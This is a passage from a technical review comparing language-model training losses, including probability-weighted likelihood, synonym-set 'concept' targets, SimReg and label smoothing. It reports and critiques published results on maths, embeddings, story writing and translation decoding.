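for $a$ below 1. As Gushchin and colleagues explain, this is the true distribution at a temperature of $1 - a$. When writers choose "glad" 60 percent of the time and "happy" 40 percent, the best predictions are:

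| $a$ | "glad" | "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only $a = 0$ gives a strictly proper scoring rule. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* proves that TaiLr isn't proper either. With these two words and $\gamma = 0.5$, TaiLr's optimum assigns a probability of 0.8 to "glad" and 0.2 to "happy". EMO's transport loss also favours the more probable word, though it depends on distance as well.

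Losing "happy" matters little if a user wants one good sentence, but it matters more if the user wants variety. For a sum with one right answer, sharpening removes only mistakes, as long as the right answer is the most common one in the data.

Sharpening is also useful when a model writes several words at once. A diffusion language model starts from a text with masked positions and can fill many of them in one step, choosing each word independently. Suppose people fill a two-word gap with "I am" 40 percent of the time and with "he is" and "she is" 30 percent each. A model trained by likelihood gets the proportions right at each position, but independent choices produce "I is", "he am" or "she am" 48 percent of the time. Applying the loss with $a = 1$ to each word raises the error rate to 100 percent, because the model always combines the most common first word with the most common second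 word and writes "I is".

Gushchin and colleagues apply the loss to the probability of the whole gap instead. With $a = 1$ the model writes "I am", and with $a = 0.5$ it writes either "he is" or "she is". They continued training one partly trained model with different losses and tested each version on school maths problems. With four steps per answer, the strongest of the five whole-gap settings solved 34.6 percent, the best word-by-word version 19.9 percent and the weakest whole-gap setting 8.1 percent. With sixteen steps, the strongest setting solved only 40.6 percent and the next strongest 49.2 percent. Because the loss gives little weight to badly predicted text, they had to start from a model that already predicted reasonably well.

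### Strong and weak starting models

Across 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains, Li and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning benefits from this kind of loss depends on how much a model already knows about the task. They measured this knowledge by the average probability the model gave the reference tokens before fine-tuning. The average was 0.76 to 0.81 for maths solutions, 0.50 to 0.59 for medical reasoning, and 0.01 to 0.07 for puzzles that show a word in large letters built from keyboard characters.

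For maths, they fine-tuned four models on 67,000 worked solutions and tested them on five sets of problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. Besides likelihood and $1 - p$, they tried a version of likelihood that leaves out every reference token with a probability below 0.2. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before | Likelihood | Likelihood, $p \ge 0.2$ only | $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
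| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

The threshold does about as well as the smooth weight, so most of likelihood's disadvantage comes from the improbable tokens. On the hardest of the five tests, training with likelihood lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 6.0 to 2.7 percent, while training with $1 - p$ raised it to 8.8 percent.

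The puzzles gave the opposite result. After training on 40,000 of them, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent of new puzzles with likelihood and none with $1 - p$. Three other models solved 0.6 to 1.3 percent with likelihood and none with $1 - p$. One likely reason is that $1 - p$ gives small gradients, only 0.01 for a reference with a probability of 0.01. But slow learning isn't the whole explanation, because training with $1 - p$ also made Qwen2.5-7B's answers less similar to the right ones. Their similarity score, out of 100, fell from 44.9 before training to 10.2 with $1 - p$, while likelihood raised it to 82.5.

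Results in other domains fit the same pattern:

| Task and model | Likelihood (%) | $1 - p$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medical questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Seven low-resource languages, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Seven low-resource languages, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 13.3 |

Li and colleagues also varied $a$ from 0.1 to 10. In maths, accuracy rose until $a$ reached about 1 and then stayed level. On the puzzles, 0.1 was best and performance fell rapidly as $a$ approached 1. In another maths test, they trained on only the 10% of reference tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability. Every loss they compared did best on these tokens alone, and far better than ordinary likelihood did on all tokens. The model has little left to learn from such tokens, which suggests that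 this fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities it already has.

The maths gains may be overstated, because all the answers were sampled at a temperature of 1. As in the original tests of EMO, the comparison doesn't include a likelihood-trained model sampled at a lower temperature, which might have closed part of the gap. Li and colleagues tested the medical questions and puzzles at a temperature of 0, where sharper predictions don't bring this advantage.

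A comparison on general instructions is consistent with the other results. After adjusting for answer length, an automatic judge preferred the answers from training with $1 - p$ in 41.0 percent of cases for a model with 3 billion parameters, 49.6 percent for 7 billion and 57.5 percent for 14 billion. The two losses shared the same settings at each size, but the learning rate was fifty times higher for the smallest model than for the largest, so differences in the models' abilities may not fully explain the trend.

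### The part played by wrong references

The theory in *Beyond Log Likelihood* compares how fast two losses raise the probability of the correct token at the very start of training. Suppose "glad" is correct, and the model gives "glad" 0.9, "happy" 0.09 and "galaxy" 0.01. Most of the references are "glad", but a few are misprints that say "galaxy". If the optimiser could move the logits directly, each reference would change the probability of "glad" at these rates, per unit of step size:

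| Reference | Likelihood | $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|
| "glad" | +0.0164 | +0.0147 |
| "galaxy" (misprint) | −0.0826 | −0.0008 |

Compared with training on $1 - p$, training on likelihood gains slightly more from each correct reference but loses about a hundred times as much from each misprint. In this example, $1 - p$ makes faster progress once more than 2 percent of the references are wrong, and likelihood makes the model worse once more than about 17 percent are wrong.

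Before a model has learned anything, it gives each of $V$ tokens the same probability. At that point, a correct reference helps it $V - 1$ times as much as a wrong one hurts it, so maximum likelihood's larger updates are better unless nearly every reference is wrong.

The general theorem for strong models requires that the model's probabilities for the correct token and the reference add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70 percent of cases. Li and colleagues offer some support for this, since 73 to 81 percent of the maths training tokens had a probability above 0.55 before fine-tuning. The theorem also requires enough wrong references. Without any, likelihood improves even a strong model faster, as the first row of the table shows. The theorem assumes that each position has only one correct token, so it doesn't cover legitimate synonyms.

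In an experiment with multiple-choice science questions, wrong references hurt likelihood training much more than training with $1 - p$. Qwen2.5-14B answered 82 percent correctly before training. Training on clean labels raised this to 95.0 percent with likelihood and 93.4 percent with $1 - p$. After Li and colleagues changed some of the training labels, accuracy with likelihood was only 27.0 percent, close to guessing among four options, while accuracy with $1 - p$ was still 91.6 percent. They describe the changes as small but don't give the amount.

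This result complicates the main conclusion, because likelihood was the better choice until the labels became unreliable, even though the model was strong on these questions from the start. A high starting probability may therefore justify using $1 - p$ mainly when the training text contains many tokens that aren't worth imitating, which is probably true of long worked solutions.

### Ranking wrong tokens by the model's own order

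Reinforcement learning offers another way to derive these weights. Suppose a model draws the next token from its own distribution and receives a reward for it. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that likelihood training is equivalent on average to giving a reward of $1/p$ for drawing the reference token and 0 for drawing any other. If the reward for the reference token were 1 instead, the loss would be $1 - p$.

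Their own method changes the reward for the reference and gives some wrong tokens a reward or a penalty:

$$r = \begin{cases} (1/p)^{(1-p)^\beta} & \text{for the reference} \\ \tilde\lambda & \text{for a wrong token among the model's 100 most likely} \\ \hat\lambda & \text{for any other wrong token} \end{cases}$$

With $\beta$, $\tilde\lambda$ and $\hat\lambda$ all at 0, this is ordinary likelihood training. A negative $\beta$ increases the reward for the reference and lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, while a positive $\beta$ does the reverse. A negative $\hat\lambda$ penalises unlikely wrong tokens, and a positive $\tilde\lambda$ protects likely ones. (The paper's discussion sometimes swaps the two symbols, but its formula and its tables agree with this description.)

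The changes are small. The reward for the reference is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood gradient by a weight of $p^{\,1-(1-p)^\beta}$. With $\beta = -0.25$, this weight is 1.01 when $p$ is 0.01, 1.14 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1.09 when $p$ is 0.9. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.98, 0.82 and 0.93.

The other two parameters do distinguish between wrong tokens, but by the model's current ranking, not by meaning. Suppose only the top two tokens counted as likely and $\tilde\lambda$ was 0.1. The downward push on "happy" would fall from 0.500 to 0.475 for model A, but for model B the same reduction would apply to "galaxy". The ranking therefore helps only when the model already ranks fitting words above unfitting ones.

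Wu and colleagues pretrained five models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of mostly general text. They then trained three of the models on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning material, followed by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Each variant changed one parameter. The variants reached similar perplexities during pretraining, but their entropies differed. The next table shows average accuracy on six maths tests after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 128 answers per problem.

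| Pretraining objective | 4B (%) | 10B (%) | 20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 20.5 | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| Lower entropy ($\beta = -0.25$) | 21.3 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| Higher entropy ($\beta = 0.5$) | 21.4 | 14.5 | 32.4 |
| Unlikely wrong tokens penalised ($\hat\lambda = -0.1$) | 21.3 | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Likely wrong tokens rewarded ($\tilde\lambda = 0.1$) | 21.2 | 14.7 | 34.1 |

The 10B and 20B models use only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters for each token, which explains how the 4B model can beat the 10B one.

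Lower entropy raised the accuracy of the two larger models by 1.8 and 1.3 points, and penalising unlikely wrong tokens helped about as much. Higher entropy made almost no difference to the 10B model and lowered the 20B model's accuracy by 2.4 points. Many researchers had expected higher entropy to provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions that the model tries. Wu and colleagues also observed that the high-entropy models' entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning, while their answers became much shorter.

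The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. For the 4B model, high and low entropy finished with equal scores, though the paper describes low entropy as better. The paper reports one result for each setting, and most of the gains are only 1 or 2 points. The detailed scores for the low-entropy 20B model also include a row copied from the 10B model, so readers can't recompute the 20B model's average of 36.1.

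### Losses that favour coverage

Average accuracy also doesn't measure the main benefit of variety, which is a better chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Wu and colleagues found that the high-entropy version of the 20B model solved 68.0 percent of problems at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the low-entropy version (67.5 percent) and the version trained with likelihood (65.6 percent). A loss that sharpens predictions may therefore remove valuable variety when a model can make several attempts, and in tasks like storytelling.

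*Improving Diversity in Language Models* argues that raising the sampling temperature, the simplest way to get more variety, often fails. The paper distinguishes precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible as real text, from recall, the share of real text that the model could produce. Raising the temperature can improve recall at first, but it also raises the probability of every unsuitable token, and in most contexts nearly the whole vocabulary is unsuitable. In programming problems, fewer than 0.1 percent of the tokens accounted for 90 percent of the probability.

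Suppose a model gives "glad" a probability of 0.594 and "happy" 0.396, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10,000 unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 1.4, the total probability of the unsuitable tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.30. The paper therefore recommends training a model for coverage and lowering the temperature later if it needs more precision.

One of its losses uses the weight $p^a$ with a negative $a$. With $a = -0.4$, the best predictions for the two words are 0.57 for "glad" and 0.43 for "happy", which is the data's distribution at a temperature of 1.4. At least in the ideal case, the loss flattens the distribution over words that occur in the data and still gives no probability to words that never occur.

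The drawback is that a reference with a probability of 0.01 now gets a weight of 6.3, whether it is a rare but correct word or a misprint. A second loss, λ-PR, skips references whose probability is already above a threshold, so it discards the kind of token that worked best in the maths experiments of Li and colleagues.

The paper compared these losses on a story-writing task, using a model with one billion parameters:

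| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Mauve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 81.4 | 8.9 | 0.104 |
| GOLD ($a = 0.5$) | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| TaiLr | 83.9 | 9.3 | 0.087 |
| Negative weight ($a = -0.4$) | 54.2 | 11.9 | 0.068 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 | 0.096 |

GOLD shows the danger of sharpening predictions on an open-ended task, since its stories were almost all plausible but covered almost none of the real ones. TaiLr changed little, probably because its $\gamma$ was only 0.00001, which leaves the weight close to 1 for all but the most improbable references. λ-PR improved recall with almost no loss of precision. However, likelihood had the best Mauve score, so none of these methods brought the stories closer to human ones by that measure.

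For programming, the paper measured precision as the success rate of a single attempt and recall as the increase in that rate when the model gets 100 attempts. This measure of recall exaggerates it when single attempts get worse. On one set of problems, the negative weight raised the same model's recall from 36.6 to 46.1 but lowered its precision from 42.0 to 30.1, so the share of problems solved within 100 attempts fell from 78.6 to 76.2 percent. With λ-PR, that share was only 54.5 percent.

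The results for an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters are better evidence for coverage training. The negative weight raised the share of problems the model solved within 100 attempts from 47.8 to 51.6 percent, while the share solved in a single attempt hardly changed, at 8.2 percent against 8.8. The paper warns that its coverage losses can be less stable in practice than likelihood.

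GEM, a method for preserving diversity during fine-tuning, aims for a similar result by another route. As Li and colleagues describe it, GEM minimises the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the data's and adds a reward for entropy. If $\gamma$ is the strength of this reward, the optimum is

$$p_i \propto q_i^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$, this again gives "glad" 0.57 and "happy" 0.43. Training contrasts real answers with answers the model generates, so the loss doesn't depend only on the reference's probability. Li and colleagues say that GEM reduces overfitting and gives more varied output. They still group it with the losses that rely on the model's existing knowledge, because it keeps the data's most likely answers ranked highest. GEM therefore aims both to protect a model from bad references and to preserve legitimate variety, whereas a single weight on $p$ with a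 positive $a$ provides that protection but removes some of the variety.

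## Whether meaning or smoothing alone produces the gains

Compared with a one-hot target, a target built from similar words adds noise, makes the model less confident and exposes it to words that the reference text doesn't contain. Any of these changes might help by itself, so a gain over plain likelihood training doesn't show that meaning mattered. A control has to keep one of the changes and remove the information about meaning.

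| Possible cause of a gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Noise in the targets | Random words in place of the synonyms |
| Lower confidence | Label smoothing or an entropy bonus |
| Exposure to more words | Likelihood training on text with synonyms substituted |
| More emphasis on some positions | A higher weight on the reference word there |
| Words that fit, whatever they mean | Random picks from the words the model already finds likely |

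Some earlier studies included one of these controls. Elbayad and colleagues found that an entropy bonus didn't help their captioning models, and Lukasik and colleagues found that random sentences helped their translation models much less than similar sentences did. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) ran three of the five controls on the same models.

### Choosing synonyms in context

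Zhang and colleagues further train existing language models with a "concept" as the target, meaning a set of words that could replace each other in a particular sentence. They apply this to nouns, verbs and adjectives that are single tokens, which make up about 24 percent of the text. At each of these positions, the original model lists its 100 most likely next tokens. After "this sticker can be", where the reference word is "placed", the list might include "attached", "put" and "installed".

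Two methods then pick the synonyms from this list. The first keeps up to ten words that have the same part of speech as the reference and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.75. The similarity is computed from word vectors that depend on the sentence, unlike those in earlier methods. The second asks an instruction-tuned version of the same model to choose. On web text, the first method found 6.0 to 8.2 synonyms per word on average, depending on the model, and the second found 2.0 to 6.7. With the second method, the smallest Falcon model returned no synonyms for two-thirds of the words.

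Choosing in context should remove many bad substitutes, but antonyms such as "dangerous" for "safe" may still get through.

### A loss on the set's total probability

If $S$ is the set of synonyms, including the reference word, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sum_{v \in S} p_v$$

This is log loss with the whole set treated as a single option, as McCutcheon's scoring rule does with pairs. How the model divides the probability within the set does not affect the loss. For the set of "glad" and "happy", the next table compares this loss with the loss from a soft target that gives each word 0.5.

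| "glad" (reference) | "happy" | Likelihood | Soft target | Set loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 (model A) | 0.916 | 0.805 | 0.105 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.163 | 1.579 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.996 | 1.579 | 0.105 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 (model B) | 0.916 | 1.956 | 0.799 |

The set loss is the same for all three models that give the pair a total probability of 0.9, and is higher only for model B, which favours "galaxy". The soft target, by contrast, penalises the second and third models for splitting the probability unevenly.

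The gradient on the logit of a word in the set is $p_i - p_i/P$, where $P$ is the set's total probability. Each step therefore resembles training on a soft target that matches the model's current proportions among the set's words. For model A, that target is 0.44 for "glad" and 0.56 for "happy". If the set includes an antonym that the model already prefers, the loss reinforces the antonym most.

Zhang and colleagues combine the set loss and likelihood with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Suppose writers choose "glad" 60 percent of the time and "happy" 40 percent, and both words have the same set. With any $\lambda$ below 1, the best predictions are still 0.6 and 0.4, because only likelihood affects the split. This avoids the blur that a fixed soft target adds. At $\lambda = 1$, which was used for the main results, nothing at these positions determines the split. Training also switches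 the set loss off whenever the set already holds 60 percent of the probability, but this happened less than 1 percent of the time.

### Synonyms against random words

The experiment used nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained for five passes on 8,000 texts of at most 256 tokens, about 2 million tokens in all. Zhang and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds on each of two collections of web text, C4 and OpenWebText.

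The main test used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The average of the model's final-layer vectors represented each sentence, and the score measured how well ranking the pairs by the similarity of their averages matched the human ranking. Another 15 embedding tasks used the same kind of vectors to classify texts, group them or find duplicate questions. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the nine models, for training on C4 with synonyms chosen by vector similarity.

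| Further training | Similarity judgements | Embedding tasks | Similarity judgements after contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 43.7 | 80.1 |
| Likelihood | 50.3 | 44.6 | 79.8 |
| Synonym sets, $\lambda = 1$ | 51.8 | 46.0 | 79.9 |
| Random sets, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 47.2 | 42.2 | 79.8 |
| Random sets, $\lambda = 1$ | 40.3 | 38.5 | 79.9 |

Training with synonym sets scored 1.6 points higher than maximum likelihood training on similarity judgements and 1.4 points higher on embedding tasks. On similarity judgements it scored higher for all nine models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Training with random sets of the same size scored lower than maximum likelihood for every model, even at the lowest weight, so noise in the targets can't explain the gain.

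But the random words came from the synonyms of all the words in the training text, so most wouldn't fit the sentence. After "I am", a random set might contain "installed" and "bridge". The control removes both similarity in meaning and fit with the sentence. Picking randomly from the model's own 100 candidates would separate the two. The distinction may matter, because Elbayad and colleagues found that common caption words did about as well as similar words.

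To test whether exposure to the alternative words could explain the gains, Zhang and colleagues made four extra copies of each text, replaced every eligible word with a member of its set, and trained models on them by likelihood. Concept training still did better on the similarity judgements and the embedding tasks. However, the replacements also changed the text before each target, and the less natural sentences may have put the models trained on them at a disadvantage.

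The gain has limited practical value because it disappears after contrastive training, a standard way to make sentence vectors. This training moves a sentence's vector towards that of a sentence that follows from it and away from that of one that contradicts it. As the last column of the table shows, it raised every model's score to about 80, even for the models trained on random sets.

The gain also needed very little data. Training with a synonym set for only one word per text gave about the same similarity scores, as did training on a quarter of the texts. A model can't learn many new synonyms from so few examples, which suggests that the training mostly changes how the vectors represent what the model had already learned.

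Concept-trained models slightly outperformed all the baselines on three tests of science knowledge. They did no better than likelihood-trained models on three tests of commonsense, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these questions depend on expectations about situations, which synonyms don't capture. Perplexity fell on nouns, verbs and adjectives, but over all tokens it was 1 to 2 points higher than with likelihood training.

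None of this tests the text the models write. Zhang and colleagues didn't try open-ended generation, where a loss that doesn't distinguish "child" from "kid" could affect style. They also left long contexts, multi-token words and pretraining from scratch for later work.

### More weight on the reference word

Concept training might help only because it emphasizes nouns, verbs and adjectives. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained more models by likelihood with a higher weight on these words, choosing a weight of 5, which gave about the same overall perplexity as concept training. These models predicted the words better than the concept-trained models did, but their similarity scores were lower in every case. Synonyms therefore aren't necessary for the perplexity gain, but they seem to be for the similarity gain.

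*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the first study, applied this control to knowledge questions too. It built a fixed list of 9,061 concepts. Two language models and the dictionary WordNet proposed synonyms for words in real sentences, and a third model rejected those that didn't fit. The target gives most of its probability to the concept that best matches the reference and its synonyms, and the rest to related concepts. Training adds a loss based on this target to the likelihood loss at about one position in 500, and a penalty at the other positions for moving away from the original model.

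The table shows accuracy on four tests of science knowledge for the smallest model of each family, from one run each.

| Further training | Llama 1B (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) | Falcon3 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Conceptizer, random synonyms | 58.6 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Conceptizer | 59.2 | 65.4 | 64.0 |
| Likelihood, extra weight on the reference | 59.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

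Random synonyms produced more than a third of Conceptizer's average gain here, but only about a fifth across all nine models in the study. The extra weight produced the whole gain without any synonyms, though that weight was extreme, about 400 times that of an ordinary position. The two methods also tied on sentiment tests, both averaging 56.7 percent. Conceptizer did give the synonyms more probability, as intended (typically 0.46 percent against 0.30 for Llama 1B), but this didn't improve the test scores.

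The similarity gain from the first study didn't reappear either. Over the nine models, Conceptizer and likelihood both averaged 52.7 on the same nine sets of sentence pairs, while random synonyms averaged 50.8. The follow-up used instruction-tuned models, much more text and full likelihood alongside the concept loss, and any of these could explain the difference. The studies' results agree on commonsense questions, where Conceptizer averaged 74.3 percent and likelihood averaged 74.4. Both studies support the claim that wrong synonyms harm sentence vectors, but the evidence that right ones improve on likelihood is less consistent.

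### Predicting synonyms and broader terms

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, had earlier trained Llama-3-8B on synonyms and hypernyms, which are broader terms such as "dessert" for "cake". They covered only nouns and took the alternatives from WordNet or from a language model. Their loss averages the log-probabilities of the words in the set:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{v \in S} \log p_v$$

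This is the soft target with equal shares from the table above. It leads a model to give "glad" and "happy" 0.5 each, even if writers prefer "glad". The choice of synonyms adds to the problem, since Iyer and colleagues list "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", even though the three need different recipes.

They also tried training with ordinary likelihood on copies of each sentence, with each copy ending in a different member of the set. The next table gives perplexities on unchanged text for two of the experiments.

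| Training | Hypernyms, all three sources | Synonyms, YouTube comments |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 63.3 | 184.4 |
| Copies, words from a language model | 55.5 | 257.4 |
| Copies, words from WordNet | 63.9 | 258.3 |
| Averaged loss, words from a language model | 243.7 | 1,281.9 |
| Averaged loss, words from WordNet | 227.7 | 1,281.9 |

Two values in the last column are identical to four decimal places, as are several other pairs, so the results may not come from separate models. Only the copies with hypernyms from a language model improved on maximum likelihood training here, and the averaged loss made results much worse.

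Iyer and colleagues report that training on concepts improved results on seven classification tests, but the scores are too unstable to support a general advantage. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one version scored 85.5 percent after further training on news, while the same method scored 32.5 percent after training on YouTube comments. The researchers controlled for the amount of training by using the same number of examples for their likelihood baselines, but they didn't test random words. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) extends the copying method to verbs and adjectives and finds that the effects depend on the part of speech.

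An older method uses broader terms only at the start of training. In *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction* (2022), a model first learns to predict the WordNet class of less common nouns, so "iron" and "magnesium" may share a target. Training then gradually returns to the exact tokens. Since the final stage is ordinary maximum likelihood training, the classes needn't leave a permanent bias.

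### Keeping different words apart

*SimReg* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses similarity between vectors, but for almost the opposite purpose. During pretraining, it compares the vectors from which a model predicts each token in a text. An added loss pulls two vectors together if the next token is the same and pushes them apart if it is different. The contexts "The cat jumps over" and "A child paints near" should therefore get similar vectors if "walls" follows both.

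SimReg has no exception for synonyms. If "glad" follows one context in a text and "happy" follows another, it pushes their vectors apart just as it would for "glad" and "galaxy". It therefore extends the equal treatment of wrong words from the loss to the vectors.

It still helped, in models trained from scratch on 13 to 52 billion tokens:

| Model | Likelihood: average of nine tests | With SimReg |
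|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 billion | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| 7 billion | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 50.4 | 51.7 |

Sun and colleagues also report that training reached a given likelihood loss more than 30 percent faster. Their comparison with rival methods is less reliable. For the smallest model, all nine of one rival's scores are exactly 0.10 higher than those of plain likelihood, which is very unlikely if the scores were measured separately.

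SimReg separates the contexts of synonyms, while concept training rewards synonyms together. Yet each method raised multiple-choice scores by about one point over maximum likelihood training, in different models and on partly different tests. A gain of that size on such tests is therefore poor evidence that a model has benefited from treating synonyms as nearly right.

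## What softened targets do to search, confidence and perplexity

Label smoothing spreads a small share of the target probability evenly over the vocabulary, regardless of meaning, so its effects show what softening does by itself. A smoothed translation model often does better than an unsmoothed one when a program searches for the most probable translation, but much worse when the program samples translations at random.

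### How a tenth of the probability adds up

Suppose a translation model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and fits its targets exactly, with a smoothing share of 0.1. Where only one token is right, the model gives it a probability of about 0.9 and every other token about 0.000003. A program that always takes the most likely token therefore still picks the right one.

With a smoothing share of 0.1, a program that samples picks a stray token about one time in ten. The chance of sampling a 30-token sentence without a stray token is then $0.9^{30}$, or 4 percent. With a share of 0.2, it falls to 0.1 percent. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) use this calculation in *DC-MBR* to explain why smoothing put many more poor translations among their models' 20 most probable whole sentences, even though it hardly changed how highly the models ranked the reference tokens.

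### Beam search

Beam search keeps only the most probable partial translations at each step, so the stray tokens rarely enter the translation. Gong, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, found that label smoothing alone raised BLEU from 31.88 to 32.20 on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. Their own method, which evens out the probabilities of neighbouring reference tokens, reached 33.04 without label smoothing and 33.47 with it.

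In *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) found a gain from 35.7 to 36.9 on the same collection of talks, but only from 31.1 to 31.3 on the larger WMT'14 data. They also tried other ways of keeping a model's entropy up, including the confidence penalty, which reverses the direction of the KL divergence between the model and a uniform distribution. The confidence penalty scored 37.5 on the talks, against 37.2 for label smoothing at its best strength, so the uniform target itself doesn't seem to matter much.

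The size of the gain fits the earlier calculation, in which softening helped most with few observations. With 608,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs, smoothing raised the beam-search score of Yan and colleagues' translator by 2.0 BLEU. With 37 million English–German pairs, it lowered the score on BLEURT, a neural network that rates translations, from 65.0 to 64.2.

Smoothing can also bias beam search towards short translations. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) points out that multiplying a token's probability by 0.9 subtracts 0.105 from its logarithm. This happens at every token, so longer translations lose more. An empty translation consists only of the end-of-text token and always gets a probability of at least 0.1/32,000. Even a perfect translation of 121 tokens gets less than that, so an exhaustive search would never return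 one.

Their remedy reverses the smoothing after training. The program subtracts a small amount from every token's probability, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. In theory, the right amount is the smoothing share divided by the vocabulary size. The table gives BLEU scores for subtracting that amount and for subtracting a thousand times as much. The beam size is the number of partial translations the program keeps.

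| Translation from English | Beam size | No smoothing | Smoothing | Exact correction | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| Czech | 200 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| German | 4 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.2 |
| German | 200 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| French | 4 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| French | 200 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 4 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
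| Chinese | 200 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

Widening the beam from 4 to 200 lowers the smoothed models' scores by 3.3 points on average and the unsmoothed models' by 2.5, so smoothing accounts for only about a quarter of the loss. The success of the largest correction also suggests that smoothing is not the main cause, since that correction removes far more than smoothing added. Liang and colleagues also left out length normalisation, a common adjustment that reduces the problem.

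*A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) disputes the effect. In its experiments, smoothing made almost no difference to length under beam search, though it lengthened sampled translations from slightly below the reference length to slightly above. Samples get longer because smoothing takes a tenth of the probability from the end-of-text token where the text should stop, and adds almost nothing to it anywhere else. The dispute has little practical importance for narrow beams, because Liang and colleagues gained no more than 0.3 BLEU from any correction at a beam size of 4.

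### Sampling and minimum Bayes risk decoding

The most probable translation isn't always a good one, and sometimes it is even empty. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses by agreement instead. The program samples $N$ translations from the model and compares each with all the others, using a score $u$ such as BLEU or BLEURT. It then returns the one with the highest average:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r} u(h, r)$$

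The samples serve both as candidates and as stand-ins for references, so stray tokens degrade both. If a smoothed model has a 4 percent chance of producing a clean 30-token sentence, the chance of getting at least one is 35 percent with ten samples and 89 percent with 50.

Yan and colleagues proposed cooling the model, which means sampling at a temperature below 1 (0.5 in the main tests). The next table gives their BLEU scores for English–Romanian translation.

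| Smoothing share | Beam search | 10 samples | 10 samples, cooled | 50 samples | 50 samples, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 29.1 |
| 0.1 | 31.1 | 25.1 | 30.9 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| 0.2 | 31.4 | 19.7 | 31.2 | 22.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.3 | 31.5 | 12.5 | 30.9 | 15.8 | 31.3 |

The strongest smoothing raised the score of beam search by 2.4 points but lowered that of minimum Bayes risk decoding with ten samples by 16.4 points. Lowering the sampling temperature more than made up for the loss without retraining, so the smoothed model had learned to translate at least as well as the unsmoothed one.

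Cooling works because it shrinks very small probabilities most. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a single right token, a temperature of 0.84 cuts the total probability of the wrong tokens from 0.1 to 0.01, and a temperature of 0.5 cuts it to less than one in a million. Yan and colleagues' formula for this equivalence omits the vocabulary size and would give 0.48 instead of 0.84. But cooling also sharpens the choice between good words. At 0.5, it turns probabilities of 0.6 for "glad" and 0.4 for "happy" into 0.69 and 0.31, whereas the exact subtraction would restore the original proportions.

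In English–German translation, cooled decoding with ten samples scored 67.9 on BLEURT, compared with 64.2 for beam search. This overstates the method's advantage, because the program also used BLEURT to choose the translations. On Romanian, cooled decoding only matched beam search in BLEU.

Users who sample a single text get no such selection among candidates. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) found that smoothing made sampled translations worse on several qualities that matter to people. Excluding very unlikely tokens during sampling should prevent most of this damage, since nearly all the probability that smoothing adds goes to such tokens.

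### Whether stated probabilities match accuracy

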